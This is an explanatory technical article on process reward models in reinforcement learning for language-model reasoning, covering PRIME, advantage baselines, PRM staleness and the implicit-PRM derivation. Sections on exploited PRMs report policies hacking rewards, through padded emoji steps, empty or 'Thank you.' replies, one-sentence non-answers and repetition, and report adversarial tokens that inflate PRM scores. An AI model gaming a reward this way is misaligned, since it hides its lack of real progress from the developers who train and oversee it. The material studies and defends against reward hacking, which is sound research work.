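# Online updating of process reward models during reinforcement learning for reasoning

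## Process rewards and the reinforcement learning loop

A process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning, either along with its final answer or instead of it. Developers can use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and an algorithm makes the better attempts more probable. The model being trained, called the *policy*, changes during training, and so does the reasoning it writes. A PRM trained on an older model's responses may then have to score text unlike its training data. Online updating continues to train the PRM during the run, using new responses from the policy. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that does this using only right-or-wrong labels on final answers.

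### One iteration on a maths problem

Each iteration begins with the policy generating several complete responses, called *rollouts*, to a maths problem whose answer the trainers already know. The policy picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. For example, one may set up an equation while another tries small cases. Cui and colleagues sampled four rollouts for each of 256 problems per iteration.

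Next an *outcome verifier*, which is a rule or a small program, gives each rollout an *outcome label*. For maths, it compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, PRIME's verifier returns the fraction of test cases that the program passes. The training algorithm turns these labels into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout did than some baseline, and uses them to adjust the policy's weights. The adjusted policy then generates a new batch of rollouts. PRIME's main run repeated this loop 592 times.

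The adjustment follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that token, and $J$ is the expected reward. Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. The expectation is over problems and the policy's own rollouts, so each iteration needs new rollouts.

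The crudest advantage is the raw outcome label, which REINFORCE uses. With labels of 0 and 1, REINFORCE makes correct rollouts more likely and ignores wrong ones, and its gradient estimates are very noisy. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) give a short proof that the average is unchanged in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one whatever the weights are, so a constant that multiplies every token's gradient averages out to zero.

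A cheap baseline is already to hand in the other rollouts for the same problem. The leave-one-out baseline (RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out) is their average reward. With $K$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. That average is 0.333 for each correct rollout and 0.667 for each incorrect one, so their advantages are +0.667 and −0.667. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +1 and each of the others would get −0.333, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem in that iteration.

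In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compare this baseline to a value function that has no parameters and is re-estimated at every training step, though it requires extra sampling. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a similar method from DeepSeek, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the rollout itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the same four labels into +1, +1, −1 and −1.

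Most implementations limit updates with clipping, a method from an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Once an update has moved a token's probability more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the gradient for that token becomes zero.

### What a single reward leaves out

RLOO and standard GRPO compute one advantage for the whole rollout and assign it to every token (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Suppose the third rollout above sets the problem up correctly, works soundly for eight lines, drops a minus sign in the ninth and carries the mistake to the end. All its tokens get −0.667, including those in the eight sound lines. If the second rollout reached the right answer through two errors that happened to cancel, both errors get +0.667. These misattributions tend to average out, because sound set-ups appear more often in correct rollouts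 than in wrong ones, but this takes many samples. Cui and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on complicated tasks, which need more reasoning steps.

A *process reward* is a reward for one step, or one token, inside the rollout. It lets the advantage vary along the response. A token cannot affect what came before it, so its credit is the sum of the rewards from that point on. If a three-step response has process rewards of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1, then before any baseline, the tokens of the first step get −0.1, those of the second −0.5 and those of the third +0.1. The second step, which went wrong, gets the most negative credit, but its penalty also makes the first step's credit negative.

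A model can learn to reason without process rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, was trained only on rule-based rewards, which checked whether the answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. According to the post-training survey by Wang and colleagues, its developers left out neural reward models to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Justifying process rewards therefore requires showing that they speed up learning or improve the final policy, and answering the objection that a policy can game a learned reward.

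### Outcome, process and value models

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a learned substitute for the verifier that estimates whether a complete response is correct. Training one requires only outcome labels. Many ORMs output a probability at every token, but Lambert notes that each token's training target is the label of the whole response, so errors in the reasoning are never labeled as errors. A PRM scores individual steps, and in its usual form it needs a label for each one.

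A *value model*, or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point if the current policy continues writing. It normally serves as a baseline, while an ORM or a PRM supplies the reward. Its targets come from the policy's own rollouts and change as the policy does, and PPO routinely trains it alongside the policy. This accepted practice is a precedent for updating a PRM during reinforcement learning.

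A value model also gives a signal at every token and is a possible alternative to a PRM, but it did not improve the average score when Cui and colleagues tested it on a policy with 7 billion parameters. After 240 training steps, PPO with a value model averaged 35.8% across seven maths and coding benchmarks, and REINFORCE without one averaged 36.0%.

Researchers do not agree on what a process reward should measure, which blurs the line between a PRM and a value model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reward a step for being correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, reward it for its potential to lead to the right answer, which is very nearly a value. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the change in that potential from one step to the next, so a step that doesn't change it earns zero.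 These definitions lead to different rewards for a step such as a false start that rules out a dead end, which is incorrect as reasoning but still useful to the solution.

### Where step labels come from

The usual practice is to train the PRM before reinforcement learning begins, on labelled steps from people or from sampling.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had human labellers mark each step of solutions by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, with supervision stopping at the first mistake. The training set holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more out of each label, the team mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, and retrained the PRM several times during the process. When used to choose the best of many sampled solutions, the final PRM solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set from MATH,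 a benchmark of competition mathematics, and clearly beat an ORM. The team did not use it for reinforcement learning. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human step annotation is reliable but still expensive and hard to scale, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes similar problems with precise step labels in general.

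Math-Shepherd labels solution steps by sampling instead of using human labellers. A second language model, the *completer*, takes the solution up to and including the step being labelled and finishes it eight times, and the verifier checks the eight answers. The *hard estimate* labels the step 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The *soft estimate* is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer.

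Both estimates are noisy. Math-Shepherd reports that the hard estimate, with four continuations and a 70-billion-parameter completer, agreed with hand labels on 86% of 160 steps. Agreement fell as the number of continuations grew, probably because more attempts make it likelier that one reaches the right answer after a bad step. Yuan and colleagues point out that the soft estimate can be too low on hard problems, where a weak completer can fail even from a good step. Both labels therefore depend on the strength of the completer as well as on the step.

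The labels were still good enough to be useful. PPO with Math-Shepherd's step rewards raised the MATH accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for PPO with an ORM.

Collecting these labels takes a lot of computation. For a ten-step response, sampling eight continuations per step means generating 80 continuations for a single problem. Each starts partway through the response, so if all steps are equally long, the 80 continuations contain about as much text as 36 full responses. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting such labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

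Developers can label steps once before a run, but keeping the labels current during the run would mean repeating that work many times. PRIME's settings produce 1,024 rollouts per iteration. If each had ten steps, labelling them all at eight continuations per step would take 81,920 continuations, in a loop that otherwise samples only the 1,024 rollouts. Cui and colleagues conclude that neither human annotation nor sampled estimates can scale to online training. Mixed approaches reduce the labelling work. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ActPRM, which asks human annotators only about steps where the automatic signal is uncertain. It still needs labels for individual steps, which the reinforcement learning loop does not produce on its own.

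### Three update regimes

A *fixed PRM* is trained before reinforcement learning starts and does not change afterwards. This is the simplest arrangement, and the only computation it adds to the loop is scoring each rollout. Its errors persist while the policy trains against them, and according to *VeriGate* (2026), policies can learn to exploit such errors.

*Refreshing in rounds* means pausing training periodically to collect responses from the current policy, label their steps, and retrain the PRM. Zheng and colleagues describe PRM development as a cycle like this, in which better policies supply better data for the next PRM. Anthropic did something similar outside reasoning in 2022, when it used new human feedback to retrain its preference models, which score whole responses according to human preferences, roughly every week. The PRM stays fixed between refreshes, so developers have to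 choose how much drift to accept in order to collect fewer labels. Retraining can also be unstable even when the policy is fixed. Lightman and colleagues kept their policy fixed but repeatedly retrained the small PRM that chose which solutions to label, and they saw instability that they could not diagnose.

*Joint updating* trains the PRM on the policy's newest rollouts inside the same loop that trains the policy. With ordinary step labels, this would require the 81,920 continuations. An *implicit PRM* makes joint updating practical because it computes token rewards from the ratio of two language models' probabilities and can learn from outcome labels alone, which the verifier has already produced for the policy update. However, the PRM still takes up memory and computing time in every iteration, and the policy learns from a reward that changes during training. The choice among the three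 regimes therefore depends on whether the PRM should change with the policy and which drawbacks are acceptable.

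## Why a fixed process reward model goes out of date, and how to tell

A fixed PRM gives a response the same score at the five-hundredth iteration as at the first, but the policy changes in the meantime, which can cause three problems. The policy can begin to write text unlike the PRM's training data. The correct score for a step can change, because the chance of finishing a solution correctly depends on which policy finishes it. And each policy update makes steps the PRM overrates more common, because those steps earn more reward than they should.

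For a PRM that predicts success, a little arithmetic keeps these causes apart. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution $s$. Let $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the chance that the model behind the PRM's training data finishes $s$ correctly, and $V_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same chance for the current policy. Then

$$\hat V(s) - V_{\text{new}}(s) = \underbrace{\hat V(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)}_{\text{scoring error}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{old}}(s) - V_{\text{new}}(s)}_{\text{drift}}$$

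A fixed process reward model makes larger scoring errors on unfamiliar text, and optimisation moves the policy towards partial solutions that the model scores too highly. Drift would still occur if the model made no scoring errors.

### Text the PRM has not seen

A PRM learns from a limited set of solutions, often written by one model or a few. During reinforcement learning, the policy's solutions can change in length, layout, wording and method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models still struggle with problems from a new domain or difficulty level and with changes in the format of the reasoning.

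In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels, and used it to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. A tenth of the problems also had a verified reward. Late in one run, some responses became long and highly repetitive but still ended in the right answer, so the verifier accepted them. The PRM didn't penalise the repetition either, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its training data containing no such patterns. Accuracy collapsed within five gradient steps of the first such responses.

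### A correct score that moves

Suppose a solution can continue in two ways. Step A starts listing cases, and step B introduces a substitution that leads to shorter but harder algebra. The old policy is poor at algebra, and the new one has become good at it.

| | Step A | Step B | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy's success rate | 60% | 30% | A, by 0.3 |
| Fixed PRM's score | 0.6 | 0.3 | A, by 0.3 |
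| New policy's success rate | 70% | 90% | B, by 0.2 |

The PRM's scores were exactly right when its training ended, and the wording of the two steps has not changed, but the scores now rank the steps in the wrong order. If one rollout takes step A and another takes step B, and each step's advantage is its score minus the other's, A gets +0.3 and B gets −0.3. The current success rates would give −0.2 and +0.2. The update therefore makes B, the better step, less likely, and the policy gets less practice at finishing from it.

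The PRM now underrates step A by 0.1 and step B by 0.6. It would still compare them correctly if the policy had improved equally from both. The comparison is wrong because the improvement was uneven, which we should expect when a policy learns a particular skill.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines a PRM's correct output as the expected outcome reward if the current policy takes an action and then carries on, so the correct output changes with the policy. Choudhury also penalises each new policy for moving far from the one whose rollouts trained the PRM, because the PRM may be less accurate for policies further from that one.

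Drift affects only some kinds of PRM. A PRM that scores whether a step is correct has a fixed target, because a valid line of algebra stays valid whichever policy finishes the solution. It can still fail on unfamiliar text or when the policy learns to exploit its errors. PRIME's PRM learns from the outcomes of whole responses, so drift can affect it.

### Steps that the PRM overrates

Scoring errors that average to zero can still mislead a policy. Suppose four possible next steps each lead to success half the time, and the PRM scores them 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average score is correct. But a policy that learns from these scores will shift towards the step scored 0.6, and its average process reward will climb from 0.5 towards 0.6 while its success rate stays at 50%. With thousands of possible steps, some errors will be much larger than 0.1.

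Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in *Reward Under Attack*. They added 100 tokens to the end of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, and adjusted the tokens to maximise the PRM's score. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, an open PRM, this raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised its average score on eight solutions to 2025 problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

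No policy was learning in this experiment, so the weakness must have been in the PRM from the start. The attack worked less well on larger or differently trained PRMs. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score from 0.287 to at most 0.352, and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the optimised tokens lowered the score.

### Ranking and calibration

A PRM can rank responses correctly and still give them inaccurate scores. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of correct–wrong response pairs in which the PRM scores the correct response higher, so it measures only the order. Random guessing gives 50%.

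*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed success rates. Of all the partial solutions that a calibrated PRM scores at about 0.8, about 80% end in the right answer. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by score and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar p_m - \bar y_m\,\bigr|$$

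Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average score and $\bar y_m$ is the fraction that succeeded. Suppose a PRM scores 600 partial solutions at 0.8, of which 50% succeed, and 400 at 0.3, of which 20% succeed. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, which is poor, even though the PRM ranks the two groups correctly.

A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several responses, but training also depends on the size of each reward, which determines the size and sometimes the direction of the update. PRIME adds the process advantage to the outcome advantage. In the earlier example of four rollouts, two of them correct, each wrong rollout had an outcome advantage of −0.667. If an early step in one of them is truly 0.1 better than the alternatives, its combined advantage should be −0.567. A PRM that ranks this step correctly but overestimates the gap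 as 0.9 gives a combined advantage of +0.233, so the update makes the step more likely instead of less likely.

Adding up step rewards can also favor longer responses. Overestimating every step by 0.2 doesn't change how the steps rank, but it adds 1.0 to the total for a five-step response and 2.0 for a ten-step one. Calibration removes the overestimate, but the total can still favor length. Five calibrated scores of 0.9 add up to 4.5 and ten add up to 9.0, although the longer response is no more likely to be correct.

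### PRIME's test of fixed and updated PRMs

In the most direct test of whether updating matters, Cui and colleagues ran PRIME with three PRMs and otherwise the same set-up. One PRM started as a copy of the SFT model, the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning begins, and was updated on the policy's rollouts. Its reward for each token is the log ratio of its own probability to that of a reference model, here also the SFT model. The two models are identical at the first iteration, so every token's reward is exactly zero.

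The other two runs used EurusPRM, which the team had trained in advance from the same SFT model on an extra 500,000 samples. EurusPRM stayed fixed in one run and was updated in the other. The extra samples came from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and none came from the policy. By the counts in the paper's appendix, about 44% came from the base model that the team had fine-tuned into the SFT model.

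To measure accuracy during the runs, Cui and colleagues paired correct responses with wrong ones and compared the PRM's reward for each whole response.

| PRM | Ranking accuracy during the run | Training reward and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, updated | Rises | Highest |
| EurusPRM, updated | Rises | Lower |
| EurusPRM, fixed | Starts high, then falls | Lowest |

The two EurusPRM runs differ only in whether the PRM was updated, so they give the cleanest evidence that updating helps. The comparison between the two updated PRMs is more surprising, because half a million extra samples made the result worse. Cui and colleagues suspect there is less distribution shift when the PRM starts from the same model as the policy and trains only on the policy's rollouts.

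The result fits the staleness account well, but it doesn't show which cause was at work, because unfamiliar text, drift and the policy's exploitation of scoring errors would each lower the fixed PRM's accuracy. The pairs may also become harder to tell apart as the policy's wrong answers start to look more like its right ones, although the updated PRMs still improved. The measure covers only the ranking of whole responses, not calibration or whether the rewards within a response fall on the right steps.

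All three runs also included verified outcome rewards, which probably limited the damage the fixed PRM could do. The experiment covers one model family, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters, in one training set-up, and the accuracies appear only as curves.

### Process reward that rises while success falls

Choudhury's experiments with AgentPRM used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the PRM were both Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and the PRM trained on 10,000 of the policy's rollouts. After 400 training steps the success rate started to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising, so tracking the process reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

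Measuring success is resource-intensive in this setting, so Choudhury tried to detect the problem without it, by training several PRMs on different parts of the data. Diverging scores could have served as a warning, but all the scores rose together. The PRMs had learned from the same policy's rollouts, which may be why they shared the same errors.

Retraining the PRM on the newest policy's rollouts raised success on unfamiliar games from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round the success rate levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the PRM beyond its training distribution.

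The effect of a larger training set is less clear. Choudhury suggests that the hacking may come from too few rollouts and proposes comparing PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts, but the published curve of reward against success covers only the smaller set. A related experiment suggests that more data steadies training. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, one policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed the PRM's training targets half and half with estimates based on 70,000 rollouts from an older reference policy, and success rose steadily to 82%. This changed both what the PRM was predicting and the amount of data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

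Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using a fixed PRM's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 3–4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had resisted the token attack, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

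To estimate how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On 2025 problems that the policy had not trained on, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, which gives the estimate that 43% of the gain was stylistic. The other 57% survived rewording, but it is unlikely to reflect much better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

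The 43% figure is for one small PRM and one policy. Still, the same kind of rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores on ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. If the small version is similar, its sensitivity to style became serious only after a policy trained against it.

### Exploits that fresh data may not fix

Some exploits have little to do with staleness, and a PRM trained on recent rollouts could reward them too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the sum of a PRM's step scores and a reward for the right answer. The policy learned to write many short steps that added nothing, and some were eventually a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy ended below that of a policy trained only on the right-answer reward.

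In the response that Gao and colleagues print, the PRM scored ordinary-looking steps above 0.9 and the empty steps near the end between 0.12 and 0.20. This ranking was correct, but every score was positive, so each extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42. Newer training data would not change this, because adding a score between 0 and 1 never lowers the total.

Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can have the opposite effect. In one version of their method, they subtracted the other responses' average process reward per step from each step's reward. Suppose that average is 0.1, and a two-step response and a six-step response each have a total process reward of 0.6. After the subtraction, the two-step response has 0.4 left and the six-step response has 0. The policy ended up writing its whole answer as one long step.

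A third exploit in their runs arose because most PRMs score each reasoning step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. The policy learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing, and the PRM scored these responses highly because they contained no error. When the step rewards were simply summed, training collapsed by training step 25. Cheng and colleagues instead credited steps according to the worst step still to come. This delayed the hacking to training step 270 in a run without verified rewards, but every such run was eventually hacked.

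Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, present evidence that the labels matter too. They trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, while the other, the unsupervised PRM, learned instead from the probabilities that the language model itself gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. They then kept both PRMs fixed while training new policies with Cheng and colleagues' method.

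Qwen2.5-7B began hacking the human-labelled PRM at about iteration 30 and started to give empty replies. It began hacking the unsupervised PRM at about iteration 100, in a milder way. It wrote one correct opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and stopped. The PRM scored these openings at 0.94 to 0.99. Two policies from the Qwen2.5-Math family completed training with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of hacking it, but both hacked the human-labelled PRM.

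The two PRMs had seen the same solutions, so unfamiliar text alone cannot explain the difference. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. This time the policy wrote complete solutions as one long step instead of giving empty replies, so the form of the hacking seems to depend more on the pattern of the labels than on the training method.

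These cases weaken the argument for updating less than they may seem to, because all the PRMs in them were fixed. An update with outcome labels would mark "Thank you." as a failure as soon as the policy started to write it, though an update with correctness labels might not, since the reply contains no mistake. Outcome labels would help less against padding, because a padded solution can still end in the right answer. How much updating helps therefore depends on whether the new labels mark the exploit as a failure.

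### How to test for staleness during a run

Tests done before training are a poor guide to how a PRM will behave during it. When Gadetsky and colleagues used their two main PRMs to choose the best of eight responses, average accuracy was 60.0% with the human-labelled PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one, yet the two behaved very differently in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks may not match its usefulness in training. A test for staleness therefore has to use the current policy's outputs.

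1. **Sample fresh rollouts at intervals.** Set aside problems with known answers that the policy does not train on, and sample several responses to each from the current policy. With 200 problems, eight responses each and a test every 25 iterations, a run the length of PRIME's would need about 6% more rollouts. Keep one batch from the starting policy for comparison.
2. **Track paired accuracy.** Pair correct and wrong responses to the same problem, since otherwise the PRM can score well simply by recognising easy problems. Average over problems so that those with many pairs do not dominate. If the PRM is being updated, score the rollouts before it trains on them.
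3. **Track calibration.** Compute the ECE, and note whether the scores are too high or too low, because a policy that exploits a PRM pushes them too high. PRIME's reward is not a probability, but the sigmoid function used in its training loss converts the reward for a whole response into one.
4. **Compare process reward with verified accuracy.** Plot both for the same rollouts. If the PRM is being updated, its scale can shift, so score the rollouts with a frozen copy as well.
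5. **Read the highest-scoring wrong responses.** Shared habits, such as padding or stopping after one step, are often obvious at a glance. Rewording a sample, as Tiwari and colleagues did, shows how much of the score depends on style.

None of these steps separates drift from scoring error, so one more measurement is needed. The starting policy and the current one can each finish the same 100 partial solutions eight times, for a total of 1,600 continuations. Eight attempts give only a rough success rate for a single partial solution, so the two policies should be compared over groups of partial solutions.

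| Pattern in the measurements | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores match the starting policy's success rates but not the current policy's | The correct score has moved |
| Paired accuracy is lower on new rollouts than on old ones, although both policies finish the same partial solutions about equally often | The text is unfamiliar |
| Process reward rises, verified accuracy does not, and the top-scoring wrong responses look alike | The policy has found steps that the PRM overrates |
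| Individual step scores look reasonable, but responses become very long or shrink to one step | The rule that turns scores into advantages is at fault |

Some failures happen too fast for a test every 25 iterations to catch. Cheng and colleagues' repetition collapse took five gradient steps, and Gadetsky and colleagues saw hacking appear as a sudden jump in reward and a sharp drop in response length. Verified accuracy, response length and the number of steps per response take almost no extra compute to record for the training batch, so developers can check them at every iteration.

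## Deriving step rewards from outcome labels

The implicit PRM, which makes joint updating practical, computes its rewards by comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. One is the PRM itself, which trains on the outcome labels. The other, the *reference model*, is usually a frozen copy of the PRM's starting model.

### The score and the token rewards

Call the PRM's probabilities $\pi_\phi$ and the reference model's $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of a response $y$ to a problem $x$ is

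$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum of token rewards:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

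A token's reward is positive if the PRM gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The reward for a step is the sum of its tokens' rewards, so developers don't have to decide in advance where steps begin and end.

Yuan and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.05$ by experiment, and PRIME uses the same value. For example, a response of 500 tokens whose log ratios average 0.04 has a score of 0.05 × 500 × 0.04 = 1.0. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts this into a predicted success rate of 0.73. With $\beta = 1$ the score would be 20 and the prediction almost exactly 1, so a small $\beta$ keeps long responses from saturating the sigmoid. Length still affects the prediction, because a response of 1,000 tokens with the same average would score 2.0, which gives 0.88. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit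 Rewards*, divide the score by the number of tokens to remove this effect.

The running sum of token rewards scores an unfinished response. After 200 tokens of the example it is 0.40, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 0.60. If token 201 is a sign in an equation, the two options might compare like this:

| Token 201 | Reference probability | PRM probability | Token reward | Running score | Predicted success |
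|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (correct) | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.020 | 0.420 | 0.603 |
| Minus (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.135 | 0.265 | 0.566 |

The penalty for the wrong sign is much larger than the reward for the right one. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a token's reward is at most $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it has no lower limit. A token to which the reference model assigns 99% probability can receive at most 0.0005. Only tokens to which the reference model gave low probability can therefore receive large positive rewards.

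### Training on right-or-wrong labels

If $\ell$ is the outcome label, the cross-entropy loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\Big[\ell \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big)\Big]$$

The response that scored 1.0 has a loss of 0.31 if its answer is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. The same formula works with the fractional labels that PRIME uses for code.

This loss uses no step labels. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability of each token in the response is $\beta(\sigma(r(y)) - \ell)$, which is the same for every token. If the example response is correct, training pushes up all 500 log-probabilities with a weight of 0.013, including those of tokens in any mistaken steps. If it is wrong, training pushes them all down with a weight of 0.037.

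Differences between token rewards come from comparing rollouts. If four rollouts share an opening and then split, two might write a plus sign and reach the right answer while the other two write a minus sign and fail. Training then pushes the rewards for the shared opening both up and down, and these changes largely cancel, while the reward for the plus sign only rises and the reward for the minus sign only falls. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, a similar mistake in another problem can also get a lower reward. A token that appears in only one rollout and resembles nothing elsewhere gets the label of the whole response.

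The log-ratio score comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. DPO can also train an implicit PRM, but it needs both a correct and a wrong response to the same problem. The cross-entropy loss uses each response separately, and Yuan and colleagues found that it still produced a useful PRM with only one response per problem. This helps during reinforcement learning, where all the rollouts for a hard problem may be wrong.

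### Why the running sum is a soft Q value

A *Q value* is the reward expected after taking a particular action in a particular situation. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running sum of token rewards is a kind of Q value (Proposition 3.1), and they use this result to justify scoring unfinished responses with a model trained on whole ones.

Write $y_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens and $q_t$ for the running sum. Every probability below is also conditional on the problem. Adding up the first $t$ log ratios gives

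$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

The proposition is that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r(y_{\le t},\,c)/\beta}\Big]$$

where $c$ is a continuation that the reference model writes from that point to the end of the response.

The proof starts by undoing the logarithm. Dividing the score by $\beta$ and exponentiating it leaves the plain probability ratio of the complete response, $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. That ratio splits into one factor for the prefix and one for the continuation. Averaging over continuations means multiplying each by its reference probability and adding up:

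$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid y_{\le t})\;\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\;\frac{\pi_\phi(c \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid y_{\le t})}$$

The reference probability of the continuation appears once above the line and once below, so it cancels. The prefix factor does not depend on $c$ and comes out of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_c \pi_\phi(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

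The last sum is 1 because the PRM's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result by induction, working backwards from the end of the response, with the same cancellation at each token.

For example, suppose the PRM assigns a prefix 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does, and only two continuations are possible. The reference model gives each continuation a probability of 0.5, and the PRM gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios for the two complete responses are 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 and 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and their average is 1.5, the prefix ratio.

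### Limits of the result

The soft Q value $q_t$ is an exponential average of the outcome reward, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. "Soft" refers to this kind of averaging, which gives extra weight to the highest scores. In the small case with $\beta = 0.05$, the two scores are 0.044 and −0.026. Their plain average is 0.009, while $q_t$ is 0.020.

Proposition 3.2 states how far apart the two can be:

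$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; q_t \;\le\; \max_c r$$

The exponential average approaches the plain average as $\beta$ goes to infinity and the maximum as $\beta$ goes to 0. The table below shows the effect when some continuations score 1 and the rest score 0.

| | Half the continuations score 1 | One in a million scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| $q_t$ with $\beta = 10$ | 0.51 | 0.000001 |
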